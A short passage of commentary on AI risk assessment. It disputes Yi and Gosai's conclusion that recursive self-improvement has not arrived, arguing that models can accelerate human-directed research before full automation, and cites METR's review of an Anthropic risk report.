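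Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived, because they expect it to require at least proficiency at tasks like these. That is plausible for a system that improves itself without human help. But models could speed up research well before they reach that level, since people can choose the problems and give the models the parts they do well. In its review of the February risk report, METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation.
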